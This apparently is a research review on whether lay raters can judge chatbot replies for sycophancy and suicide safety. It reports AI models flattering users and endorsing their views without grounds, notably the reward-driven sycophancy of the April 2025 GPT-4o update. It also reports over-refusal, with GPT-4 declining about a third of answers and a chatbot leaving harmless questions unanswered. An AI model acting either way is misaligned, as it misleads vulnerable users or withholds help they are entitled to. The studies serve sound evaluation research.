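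The finding on helpfulness is also weaker than it first looks. In a check on 1,000 posts, the friend persona scored 0.52 points above the default on the three Endorse behaviours, and the therapist persona 0.16 below it, on a total that runs to 12. A reader might reasonably find replies that differ so little equally helpful. In the May version, 68 lay raters gave all three personas low marks, with average helpfulness between 0.97 and 1.29 out of 4, which left little room for one to score below another. On venting posts, the therapist persona's 1.29 was not significantly higher than the friend's 0.97. These results show that helpfulness ratings from a group of this size would not have alerted a developer to the friend persona's extra endorsement, but they don't establish that people value the two kinds of reply equally.

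### Obvious agreement and subtle endorsement

Lay raters easily notice agreement when it is strong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to read a conversation in which a chatbot either flattered or challenged the user. In one study of 291 people, the flattering chatbots averaged 4.46 out of 5 on "uncritical agreement" and the challenging ones 2.70, a gap of more than two standard deviations. A second sample of 295 people also showed a large gap.

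This is compatible with the misses that Chi and colleagues found. Rehani and colleagues compared groups' average ratings of whole conversations with chatbots given opposite instructions, while Chi and colleagues asked about individual replies from one model, which differed much less. Rehani and colleagues also asked easier questions. Raters had to say whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points or questioned the user's assumptions, all of which are visible in the text, but not whether the agreement was justified. In the birthday exchange, it is easy to see that the chatbot agrees with the woman, but harder to notice that it has no grounds for saying what the sister knew.

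In both studies, scores for uncritical agreement were unrelated to trust in the chatbot but rose with perceived empathy, at a correlation of 0.34. Lower trust was associated only with perceived fawning, where the chatbot seemed to flatter the user or seek their favour. The correlation between agreement and empathy differs from the near-zero link between Soothe and Endorse in Chi and colleagues' data. The materials were different, but one plausible explanation is that warmth and agreement are separate behaviours that readers tend to experience as one. If so, lay readers will give some credit for agreement when they rate empathy.

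Some users object to sycophancy without prompting from a researcher. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns in about 9% of them. One user described people who withdraw from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them the friends are the problem. People who join such discussions have already thought about sycophancy, so they probably notice it more often than most users.

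### The GPT-4o update

Developers also collect approval from users directly, and this misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

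During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. The company's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

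Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases based on such impressions if necessary, even when user tests look good.

The case is weaker evidence for the value of clinical expertise than it might seem. These testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, not clinicians, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Users' ratings had helped to create the problem, but users also noticed it. Their feedback helped OpenAI recognise it within two days of the release, as the company monitored early use and internal signals.

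### What people reward

Experiments can separate the effect of agreement from the other differences between two versions of a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with an approving or disapproving chatbot.

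People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the approving chatbot also felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or mend things, by about half a point. People often described the chatbots that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the influence came from the endorsement rather than the warmth.

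The imagined conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers, presumably mostly lay people, had already judged from the outside that the writer was in the wrong. The participants, who had to imagine being the writer, gave a higher rating to the reply that excused the fault. Lay raters may therefore be worse at judging endorsement when the question invites them to identify with the user. Chi and colleagues asked such a question in May, when they had raters imagine having written the post and say how much they would want the reply. Neither team had raters judge the same replies from both viewpoints.

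Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The sycophantic chatbot still scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and on making people feel validated and capable, by 0.73. The two scored about the same on practical information. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

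The neutral comparison also weakens the evidence of harm from a single conversation. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no less willing to see the other side. Part of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from disapproving chatbots that made people feel less in the right. Over three weeks, however, people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot kept reporting that it understood them better, but they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The satisfaction measure was exploratory.

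Approval is also a poor guide to how sycophantic a chatbot is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary model. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary model ended up correct 59.6% of the time and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

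On a test of social advice, the two deliberately sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of replies, but the milder version accepted the user's framing of the situation 59% of the time and the stronger one 72%. A rater who scored only validation would have scored them the same. However, the policy discussions carried much lower emotional stakes than a request for support, and the accurate version may have received lower ratings because its tone was colder.

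Ratings from everyday use suggest that users sometimes recognise a bad influence only after it has affected what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which an AI assistant could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was also above average where the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where the assistant had distorted a user's value judgements or actions.

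## Can lay raters tell a safe reply to a suicidal person from a dangerous one?

People training for crisis work learn to ask directly whether someone is thinking about suicide. If the person says yes, they ask about a plan, the means to carry it out and any earlier attempt, to help gauge how urgent the danger is. They listen without judging, avoid playing the situation down, and connect the person with further help. Royal (2003), in *Knowledge of Suicide Intervention Skills*, describes this approach as more directive than ordinary counselling because the first aim is to keep the person alive.

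Researchers now expect similar things of chatbots. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) checked whether a reply named the danger, showed concern, encouraged the person to reach out, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited them to keep talking. A reply that only gives a phone number would fail most of these checks.

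### Why good replies can look wrong

A direct question about suicide is the part of a reply most likely to alarm an untrained reader. In a survey of 3,002 Australian adults, 30.5% thought that asking someone about suicide could make them start thinking about it (Nicholas, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2020, *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*). The expert panel for *Suicide first aid guidelines for Sri Lanka*, however, endorsed the statement that asking a suicidal person about their thoughts does not make them more likely to act. A rater who believes the myth could mark a chatbot down for asking about suicide, even though that question is the most important part of its reply.

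The good practices listed in *Effects of the Mental Health First Aid for the suicidal person course* include asking follow-up questions about a suicide plan, which can sound morbid, and letting people talk about their reasons for dying as well as for living, which a reader could mistake for encouragement.

Replies that experts advise against often sound kind. Nicholas and colleagues' examples include trying to solve the person's problems, saying you know exactly how they feel, and telling them how much their death would hurt their family. Someone who already feels like a burden may hear the last reply as blame.

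The public seems better at recognising good actions than at rejecting bad ones. *Supportive actions towards people with mental health problems in the community* reports another Australian survey, which covered mental-health problems in general. The median share of people who intended to take an action was 87% for actions that experts recommend and 41% for actions that they do not.

"Correct" here mostly means that experts agree. *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour* (Ross, Kelly and Jorm, 2014) used the Delphi method, in which a panel rates possible advice over several rounds. Expert agreement is weaker evidence than a trial showing which replies prevent suicide attempts.

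### The Suicide Intervention Response Inventory

Neimeyer and MacInnes published the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI) in 1981 to check whether crisis-centre training worked. Each of its 25 items gives a remark from a person at risk and two possible replies from a helper. People taking the original test were asked to pick the better reply. Highly trained helpers did so well that the test could not detect further improvement (a ceiling effect).

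In the 1997 revision, the SIRI-2, Neimeyer and Bonnelle kept the remarks and replies but asked people to rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score for a reply is its distance from the average rating of seven experts on suicide and death. The scoring omits one remark because the experts could not clearly separate its two replies. The total is the sum of the distances for the other 48 replies, and lower is better.

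In an invented item, a man says, "They'd all manage better without me." One helper asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The other says, "Don't talk like that! Your family loves you and you have so much ahead of you." Suppose the experts rate the question +2.7 on average and the reassurance −2.4.

| Rater | Rating of the question | Rating of the reassurance | Score for the item |
|---|---|---|---|
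| Ana | +3 | −2 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Ben | +2 | −1 | 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1 |
| Cal | −1 | +2 | 3.7 + 4.4 = 8.1 |

Cal finds the question shocking and the reassurance warm. Ana and Ben both prefer the question, so the original test would have given them the same score. The SIRI-2 score also reflects that Ben rates the reassurance too highly.

Ana could not have done any better, since she had to use whole numbers. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest possible total as 12.90 rather than 0, probably because raters must use whole numbers. If Ben's 2.1 were repeated over 24 remarks, his total would be about 50, close to the average for many real groups. Judging by the spread of the experts' ratings, a rater who gave every reply a 0 would score about 80 to 105.

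### Scores by level of training

The table combines Royal's results with some of the earlier ones that McBain and colleagues collected.

| Group | Without training in the study | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology PhD students, US | 45.4 | |
| Clergy, Canada | 45.6 | |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers, Belgium | 47.5 | |
| Crisis-line volunteers, Canada | 47.6 | |
| School staff, US | 52.9 | 49.9 |
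| Graduate students outside counselling, Canada | 53.2 | |
| Master's-level counselling students, US | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| Psychiatrists, Italy | 55.7 | |
| Front-line health workers, UK | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| General practitioners, Italy | 91.1 | |

Of these groups, school staff are the closest to lay raters. The graduate students outside counselling roughly approximate academic raters, though most were studying religion or leadership, and they had an average of eight hours' training in suicide intervention. Neither group did noticeably worse than the counselling students who had not yet taken a suicide course. General counselling training may therefore add little to this skill, although the comparison is across separate studies.

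Royal compared 42 crisis-line volunteers, 26 graduate students and 30 members of the clergy. The volunteers scored 5.6 points better than the students, or about 0.38 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen volunteer would score better than a randomly chosen student about 61% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either no difference or a large one. The clergy did slightly better than the volunteers, although they averaged only four hours of suicide training and the volunteers averaged 28.

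Gains from training varied widely. If scores in the other studies spread as widely as in Royal's (a standard deviation of 14.8), the counselling students improved by about 0.9 standard deviations, the British health workers by 0.7 and the school staff by only 0.2. The test may explain part of this difference. Coohey, Neblett and Knox (2022), in *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory*, report that measures used to evaluate Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, the programme the school staff took, have tended to miss improvement across a broad range of skills. Their replacement test has ten scenarios with three replies each and detected gains even among trainees who were already skilled.

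Cotton and Range (1992), in *Reliability and Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, tested 177 practice teachers and 26 crisis volunteers with the original SIRI. The teachers who received training improved, and experienced volunteers beat inexperienced ones, as they should if the test measures skill. But Cotton and Range called its validity modest, partly because the items did not fall into the same groups of skills as in earlier work. They also suggested changing the format to reduce the ceiling effect. The SIRI-2 does appear to be more sensitive. Among people taking advanced training, the change in SIRI-2 scores corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.50, against 0.08 for the original. (This is the share of the variation that goes with training, once other known sources of variation are set aside.)

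The Italian results are a reason not to read the SIRI-2 as a ranking of professions. General practitioners there would have done as well by marking every reply 0, and it's hard to believe they know that little. Translation, or local customs that differ from the panel's, could account for some of the gap. Belgian general practitioners averaged 51.1.

The test's replies are short remarks by human helpers, while a chatbot may write several paragraphs that mix a good question, some false reassurance and a crisis number. A person who rates the short replies well might still struggle to weigh such a mixture. Royal, and McBain and colleagues, both acknowledge that recognising a good reply is easier than producing one under pressure.

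### Language models take the test

McBain and colleagues gave the SIRI-2 to three language models in the summer of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than the counselling students after their course. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as the PhD students, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, slightly worse than untrained school staff.

The models ordered the replies much as the experts did, with correlations of 0.96 for Claude, 0.93 for ChatGPT and 0.81 for Gemini. But all three were too lenient. ChatGPT rated replies 0.87 points higher than the experts on average, Gemini 0.73 and Claude 0.61. The absolute differences between ChatGPT's ratings and the experts' added up to 45.7 points over 48 replies, and its average implies that nearly 44 of those points came from rating replies too high.

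A model that ranks replies correctly can still pass dangerous ones if a developer applies a fixed cutoff to its scores. The models' scores may also partly reflect memorization. The SIRI-2 has been in print since 1997, and Royal's thesis, which is online, includes it as an appendix, so the items may have been in the models' training data.

All three models are now well out of date. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* still lists these scores, and nobody seems to have published SIRI-2 results for newer models.

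The leniency may depend on how researchers ask for the judgement. McBain and colleagues gave the models only the test's original instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o judged chatbot conversations with a detailed rubric and was too strict almost as often as it was too lenient. In 4.5% of 1,350 comparisons with a clinician's rating, it failed to flag a high potential for harm that the clinician had flagged, and in 3.9% it flagged one that the clinician had not.

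### Crowdworkers and experts on suicide risk in posts

Lay raters have to recognize how much danger a person is in before they can judge whether a reply is safe. Recognizing danger appears to be a separate skill from judging replies. In Royal's sample, SIRI-2 scores had almost no correlation (−0.04) with scores on a quiz about the warning signs of suicide.

In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), five crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and two experts then labelled the tweets on which the crowdworkers were not unanimous. Where the experts agreed, the crowd's combined label matched theirs about 84% of the time. This is encouraging because the comparison excluded the easiest tweets, though it also excluded those on which the experts disagreed. Some annotators labelled messages as supportive or helpful when those messages could have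 made a suicidal reader feel worse.

In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) had experts and crowdworkers rate the suicide risk of the same 245 people, who had all posted on SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and those worried about them. The experts were four specialists in suicide risk assessment, one of them still a doctoral student. The crowdworkers had to pass a short test first. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. It averaged 0.81 between pairs of experts and was 0.55 among the crowdworkers.

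| Experts' verdict | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low risk | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate risk | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe risk | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd agreed with the experts on half of the people, rated 84 too high and 38 too low. It identified 34 of the 44 severe cases (77% sensitivity) and rated only two of the ten it missed below moderate. It also raised many false alarms, as the experts agreed with 35% of its 96 severe ratings.

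One possible explanation is that lay raters mistake distress for suicide risk. Royal's review of the crisis literature separates how upset a person is from how likely they are to attempt suicide, since many people in great distress are not suicidal. Distress is usually easier to see in a post than suicide risk.

The instructions probably contributed too, because raters had to go by the most alarming post even if a later one suggested that the danger had passed. Some experts also leaned towards caution. Two of the four got the crowdworkers' detailed instructions, while the other two got only brief ones and relied on their training. The pair with brief instructions rated 53 people higher than the other pair did, and only 23 lower.

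The setting may matter even more. SuicideWatch is a forum about suicide, which puts readers on guard. Shing and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Homan and colleagues in which two novices labelling tweets tended instead to see no distress where the expert saw a little. A casual hint in a long conversation about work or homework may be closer to those tweets than to a SuicideWatch post.

None of these studies checked what happened to the people who wrote the posts. Even clinicians predict suicide poorly, so the studies can show whether lay raters agree with experts, but not whether the experts' judgements predict outcomes.

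### Thirty questions rated by 13 clinicians

McBain also led a 2025 study in which 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide from 1 to 5, according to how easily someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The questions ranged from statistics to requests for dangerous information. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times.

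None of the chatbots directly answered any very-high-risk question, while ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk ones. Between these extremes, the chatbots' responses did not follow the clinicians' risk scale. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and Claude 69%, but Gemini only 20%. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions did not differ statistically from the odds for very-low-risk ones.

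Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, repeated the test on five newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the consumer versions, the models directly answered 4.6% of very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of high-risk ones. The rates rose to 24.8% and 80.1% through the interfaces outside developers use to build apps. Ratings of a company's own chatbot therefore don't show that another app built on the same model is safe.

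The clinicians in this research decided which questions were dangerous. Checking whether a reply answered a question needed much less expertise. Cantor and colleagues gave that task to a small language model, which agreed with trained human coders on 289 of 300 replies (a kappa of 0.89). Lay raters could probably do it too. It is unknown whether they could also have rated the questions, because neither study tested this. The 13 clinicians, three psychiatrists and ten psychologists, were a small convenience sample, and another panel might have rated the questions differently.

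A direct answer can be the safe one, though. If someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, giving them a crisis line and urging them to call counts as direct, while refusing to discuss the subject counts as indirect. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs four of the six authors. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, which they present as a strength, but it also answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions. A rater who assumes that not answering is safe would rate Ash very highly and overlook the harmless questions it left unanswered.

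### Missing danger or overstating it

The SuicideWatch results suggest that lay raters overestimate the danger a person is in, at least when they already expect it from the setting. They probably underestimate the danger of bad replies, though the evidence for this is indirect. Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers generally rated supporters generously, and a substantial minority of the public would offer kinds of help experts discourage.

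Even people with relevant training make this kind of mistake. Neimeyer and Pfeiffer analysed the SIRI answers of 121 medical residents and 94 master's-level counsellors in *The Ten Most Common Errors of Suicide Interventionists*. Most generally chose well, but the common errors included superficial reassurance, giving advice and failing to assess whether the person intended suicide. A rater with the same habits would excuse a comforting chatbot reply that never asks about suicide.

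Researchers could answer this question with little effort using the SIRI-2, but the test's usual total score doesn't show whether a rater scored replies too high or too low. A rater who scores every reply one point too high gets about the same total as one who scores every reply one point too low, although only the first would approve dangerous replies. McBain and colleagues reported the direction of the errors for the language models they tested, but the human scores they collected are totals. The table above therefore shows how far school staff and graduate students were from the experts, but not in which direction.

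If lay raters do make both mistakes, an evaluation that uses them would send too many users for urgent review and approve too many of the replies those users received. The first error takes up clinicians' time, but the second is more serious.

A planned study may provide better evidence on the first error. Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals*, found no published study that directly compared the general public, mental-health professionals, trainees and other health workers on how they assess suicide risk. They plan to have ten such groups judge the same pool of 18 written cases. Half of the participants will receive about five minutes of training and a structured scale. Participants will rate the danger to the person in each case, but they will not rate anyone else's reply.

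## Do clinicians and the public reach different verdicts on chatbots?

Clinicians do not always judge chatbots more harshly than the public does, even though lay raters tend to be generous and often miss endorsement. Psychiatrists in one study rated chatbots' empathy more highly than volunteers did. In most studies that compare chatbot replies with human ones, both professionals and the public prefer the chatbot.

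### What the public prefers

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 online participants. Participants read short accounts of happy and unhappy experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated each reply's compassion out of 5 and chose the better one.

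In the third experiment, the human replies came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 for compassion, and the volunteers' replies averaged 3.47. Participants who didn't know who had written the replies chose GPT-4's 74% of the time.

The paper calls the volunteers experts, but the task made little use of their training. They normally talk to people in crisis by phone, whereas here they wrote a few lines in reply to invented situations, half of them happy. The researchers also picked five ordinary people from a group of ten for their compassionate writing, and lay raters found their replies no less compassionate than the volunteers'. Either crisis training makes little difference to a short written reply, or lay raters can't see the difference.

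In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how validating each reply was. The questions covered both acknowledging the person's feelings and agreeing with the person, so GPT-4's higher validation score (3.54 against 3.24) may partly reflect how much its replies agreed.

A larger study found the same preference when the human writers were physicians. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, asked 1,454 lay participants to imagine they had posted a medical question on Reddit and to rate one answer to it. The 65 questions and their answers came from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which three health professionals found ChatGPT more empathic than the physicians. The lay participants also found ChatGPT more empathic. Most of these questions were about general health, so the result applies only indirectly to mental-health support.

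### What happens when raters know the author

Ruben and colleagues randomly assigned each participant an answer written by ChatGPT or a physician, and independently varied whether they told the participant that a chatbot or a physician had written it. The table shows the average empathy ratings out of 5.

| Actual author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
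| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The text changed the rating by about one point, and the label naming its author changed it by about 0.3. In a separate test in the paper, the difference between the texts was 0.65. With truthful labels, ChatGPT still scored 0.72 higher. The analysis left out anyone who couldn't name the stated author, so the label probably matters less to inattentive readers.

In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, telling participants who wrote each response cut GPT-4's lead on compassion from 0.83 to 0.38 and its share of choices from 74% to 62%. The review *AI-Generated Empathy*, which the Association for Psychological Science attributes to Desmond Ong and colleagues, describes the same two opposing effects across recent research. People tend to prefer AI responses, but less so when they know an AI wrote them.

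People may still want a reply from a human even if they prefer what an AI writes. Michael Inzlicht's website describes four studies led by Joshua Wenger in which participants could choose whether a human or ChatGPT responded to them. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic.

Clinicians seem to respond to authorship too. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed clinicians in Sweden to rate answers to letters from a newspaper's advice column. GPT-4 wrote half of the answers, and psychologists, psychotherapists or psychiatrists wrote the rest. GPT-4's answers scored higher on emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05) and slightly, but not significantly, higher on scientific quality.

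These clinicians guessed correctly who had written the answers only 45% of the time, but almost 94% of the time they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. For emotional empathy, they gave 4.12 to answers they attributed to experts and 2.42 to answers they attributed to AI.

Franke Föyen and colleagues see this as a bias towards experts, but the clinicians may have guessed that an answer was human because they liked it. The gap of 1.7 points is more than five times the effect of the randomly assigned labels in Ruben and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different raters and texts, but much of the gap probably arose because clinicians guessed the author from the answer's quality.

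Labels can also create a false difference between the groups. If clinicians rate unlabelled replies while the public sees that a chatbot wrote them, the public will look harsher even if both groups have the same standards.

### Who judged empathy in the meta-analysis

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. Chatbots scored significantly higher in all but two, both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies with data suitable for pooling, ChatGPT had an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20), so a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

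That average combines results ranging from a human advantage of 0.99 standard deviations to a ChatGPT advantage of 2.08, and the ratings came from a mixture of raters.

| Raters | Studies |
|---|---|
| Health professionals only | 5 |
| Health professionals and stand-ins for the patient | 3 |
| Health professionals and lay people | 3 |
| Stand-ins for the patient only | 1 |
| Medical students | 1 |
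| A psychology undergraduate and a psychologist intern | 1 |
| Researchers who coded the transcripts | 1 |

Health professionals helped to judge empathy in 11 of the 15 studies in the meta-analysis, and the people who had asked for help judged it in none. Only one study was about mental-health support, and its raters were an undergraduate and an intern, so the meta-analysis can't show what clinicians think of chatbots' mental-health replies.

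In some studies, professionals and others rated the same answers, and neither group was consistently harsher. Surgeons and patients both preferred ChatGPT's answers about thyroid problems. For answers about lupus, the preference for ChatGPT was significant only among specialists when the answers were in Chinese, and only among patients when they were in English. In one dermatology study, physicians significantly preferred the human answers, and lay raters leaned the same way.

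A small rheumatology study that Ruben and colleagues cite fits the common assumption better. Four rheumatologists rated a chatbot's answers below physicians' answers for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference, but 17 patients rated the two about the same.

### Users and therapists on the same answers

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of clinicians and the public in mental health. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists each rated three pairs, without being told that AI was involved.

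Both groups rated the models' answers higher on all five shared criteria: whether the answer was clear, supportive and respectful, whether it addressed the question, and whether they liked it overall. The therapists also rated whether each answer was professionally acceptable, and they rated the models' answers higher on that too.

The evidence from the therapists is weaker. All 18 of their results were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but only three met the stricter 0.1% threshold that Wang, Keedy and colleagues used to allow for multiple tests. All 15 of the public's results met it easily. The therapists' preference may still have been just as strong, because there were only 23 of them, compared with 150 members of the public, and a smaller group produces less significant results for the same preference.

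The study did not test whether the groups differed, but its p-values allow a rough comparison. Each p-value corresponds to a z-score, and dividing that by the square root of the number of raters gives an effect size. Zero means no preference, and 0.5 is conventionally large. For overall liking, the results are:

| Model compared with therapists' answers | Public | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.48 |
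| Gemini | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The two groups look similar on average. But with only 23 therapists, each of their figures could easily be off by 0.3, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Therapists in the study also had little chance to use their knowledge of safety, because Wang, Keedy and colleagues had already checked all the answers to make sure that none contained harmful content. The raters mostly judged qualities that don't require clinical training.

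The therapists expressed reservations when asked about using chatbots. Only about a quarter would recommend one to patients for general mental-health information, and 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend one for the kind of advice people get in therapy. One therapist worried that chatbots could miss safety concerns. The public was cautious too, with 76% preferring help from a human therapist, although more than 40% said they were likely to use a chatbot for mental-health questions.

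### One hundred professionals and their safety flags

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collected more detailed judgements from 100 mental-health professionals. Most were licensed, but some were trainees or worked under supervision. They rated the answers that GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and online therapists gave to 100 questions from Counsel Chat. Five professionals rated each of the 400 answers, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. They did not know the source of each answer or that some came from AI.

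Raters judged each answer on six dimensions. They scored overall quality, empathy and specificity (how well the answer fits the person's situation) from 1 to 5, and factual consistency from 1 to 4. They also scored toxicity, which includes dismissive or stigmatising language, from 1 to 5, where lower is better. For medical advice, they marked whether the answer gave guidance that only a licensed professional should give.

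| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Online therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy | 3.37 | 4.22 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity | 3.46 | 4.63 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Flagged for medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% | 17% |

All three models scored higher than the therapists on every dimension, though Gemini's lead on empathy was tiny. Llama scored highest on five dimensions, but raters flagged its answers for medical advice about twice as often as the other models' answers. A developer looking only at overall quality would choose Llama without noticing how often its answers were flagged.

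Therapists' responses had the highest rate of flags, so the flags don't show that the models were more dangerous than the therapists. The flagged advice also varied widely in seriousness. GPT-4 occasionally recommended specific medication, which could do real harm, while other flags were for suggesting cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. Some of the flags on therapists' responses fit oddly with the study's own definition, because the therapists were licensed, although they hadn't assessed the person.

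Avoiding flags can make answers less helpful. GPT-4 declined to help and recommended a professional in about a third of its answers. The most common complaints about its low-rated answers were that they were unconstructive (49%) and not personal enough (41%).

Raters also differed in how often they flagged medical advice. On 64 answers rated by people at every level of experience, those with one to three years' experience flagged 19% and those with five to ten years flagged 2%. Li and colleagues don't report how well raters agreed on this dimension, so a flag is better treated as a reason to review the answer than as proof that it is unsafe.

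Li and colleagues then gave nine language models the same answers and criteria. Most of these AI judges gave higher scores than the professionals, and their scores for the factual consistency of other models' answers were often near perfect. They gave every answer the lowest toxicity score, even though the professionals had given the therapists' answers an average of 2.56. Most AI judges also missed every sentence that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or incorrect.

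These misses are stronger evidence against the AI judges than their rankings are. The paper stresses that every AI judge ranked Gemini above GPT-4 while the professionals ranked GPT-4 higher, but the professionals' averages for the two differed by only 0.02.

### What 17 therapists objected to

Professionals' objections are clearer when they can explain them. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, recruited 17 licensed therapists with 3 to 49 years' experience. The therapists first wrote their own replies to two scripted users. One was torn between his girlfriend and his family, and the other described depression and social anxiety before revealing suicidal thoughts. The therapists then read the same users' conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, commenting aloud as they read.

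The therapists often praised the chatbots for validating feelings and reflecting what the user had said. They mainly objected that the chatbots gave advice before finding out enough. One therapist pointed out that the man might have met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. Another said that encouraging him to reason with his father could fail in a family where nobody argues with the father, and might make him stop talking.

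The content of the replies supports this objection. Over the two conversations, therapists asked for more detail an average of 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions. Seven chatbots, including the three the therapists reviewed, asked for more detail an average of 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions.

Some of the advice seemed too generic. One therapist hated ChatGPT's suggestion to do something relaxing, which felt dismissive. The same therapist objected when Pi told the man it was unfortunate that his girlfriend had reacted "with anger and threats", because Pi hadn't heard her side. Lay raters often miss this kind of one-sided endorsement.

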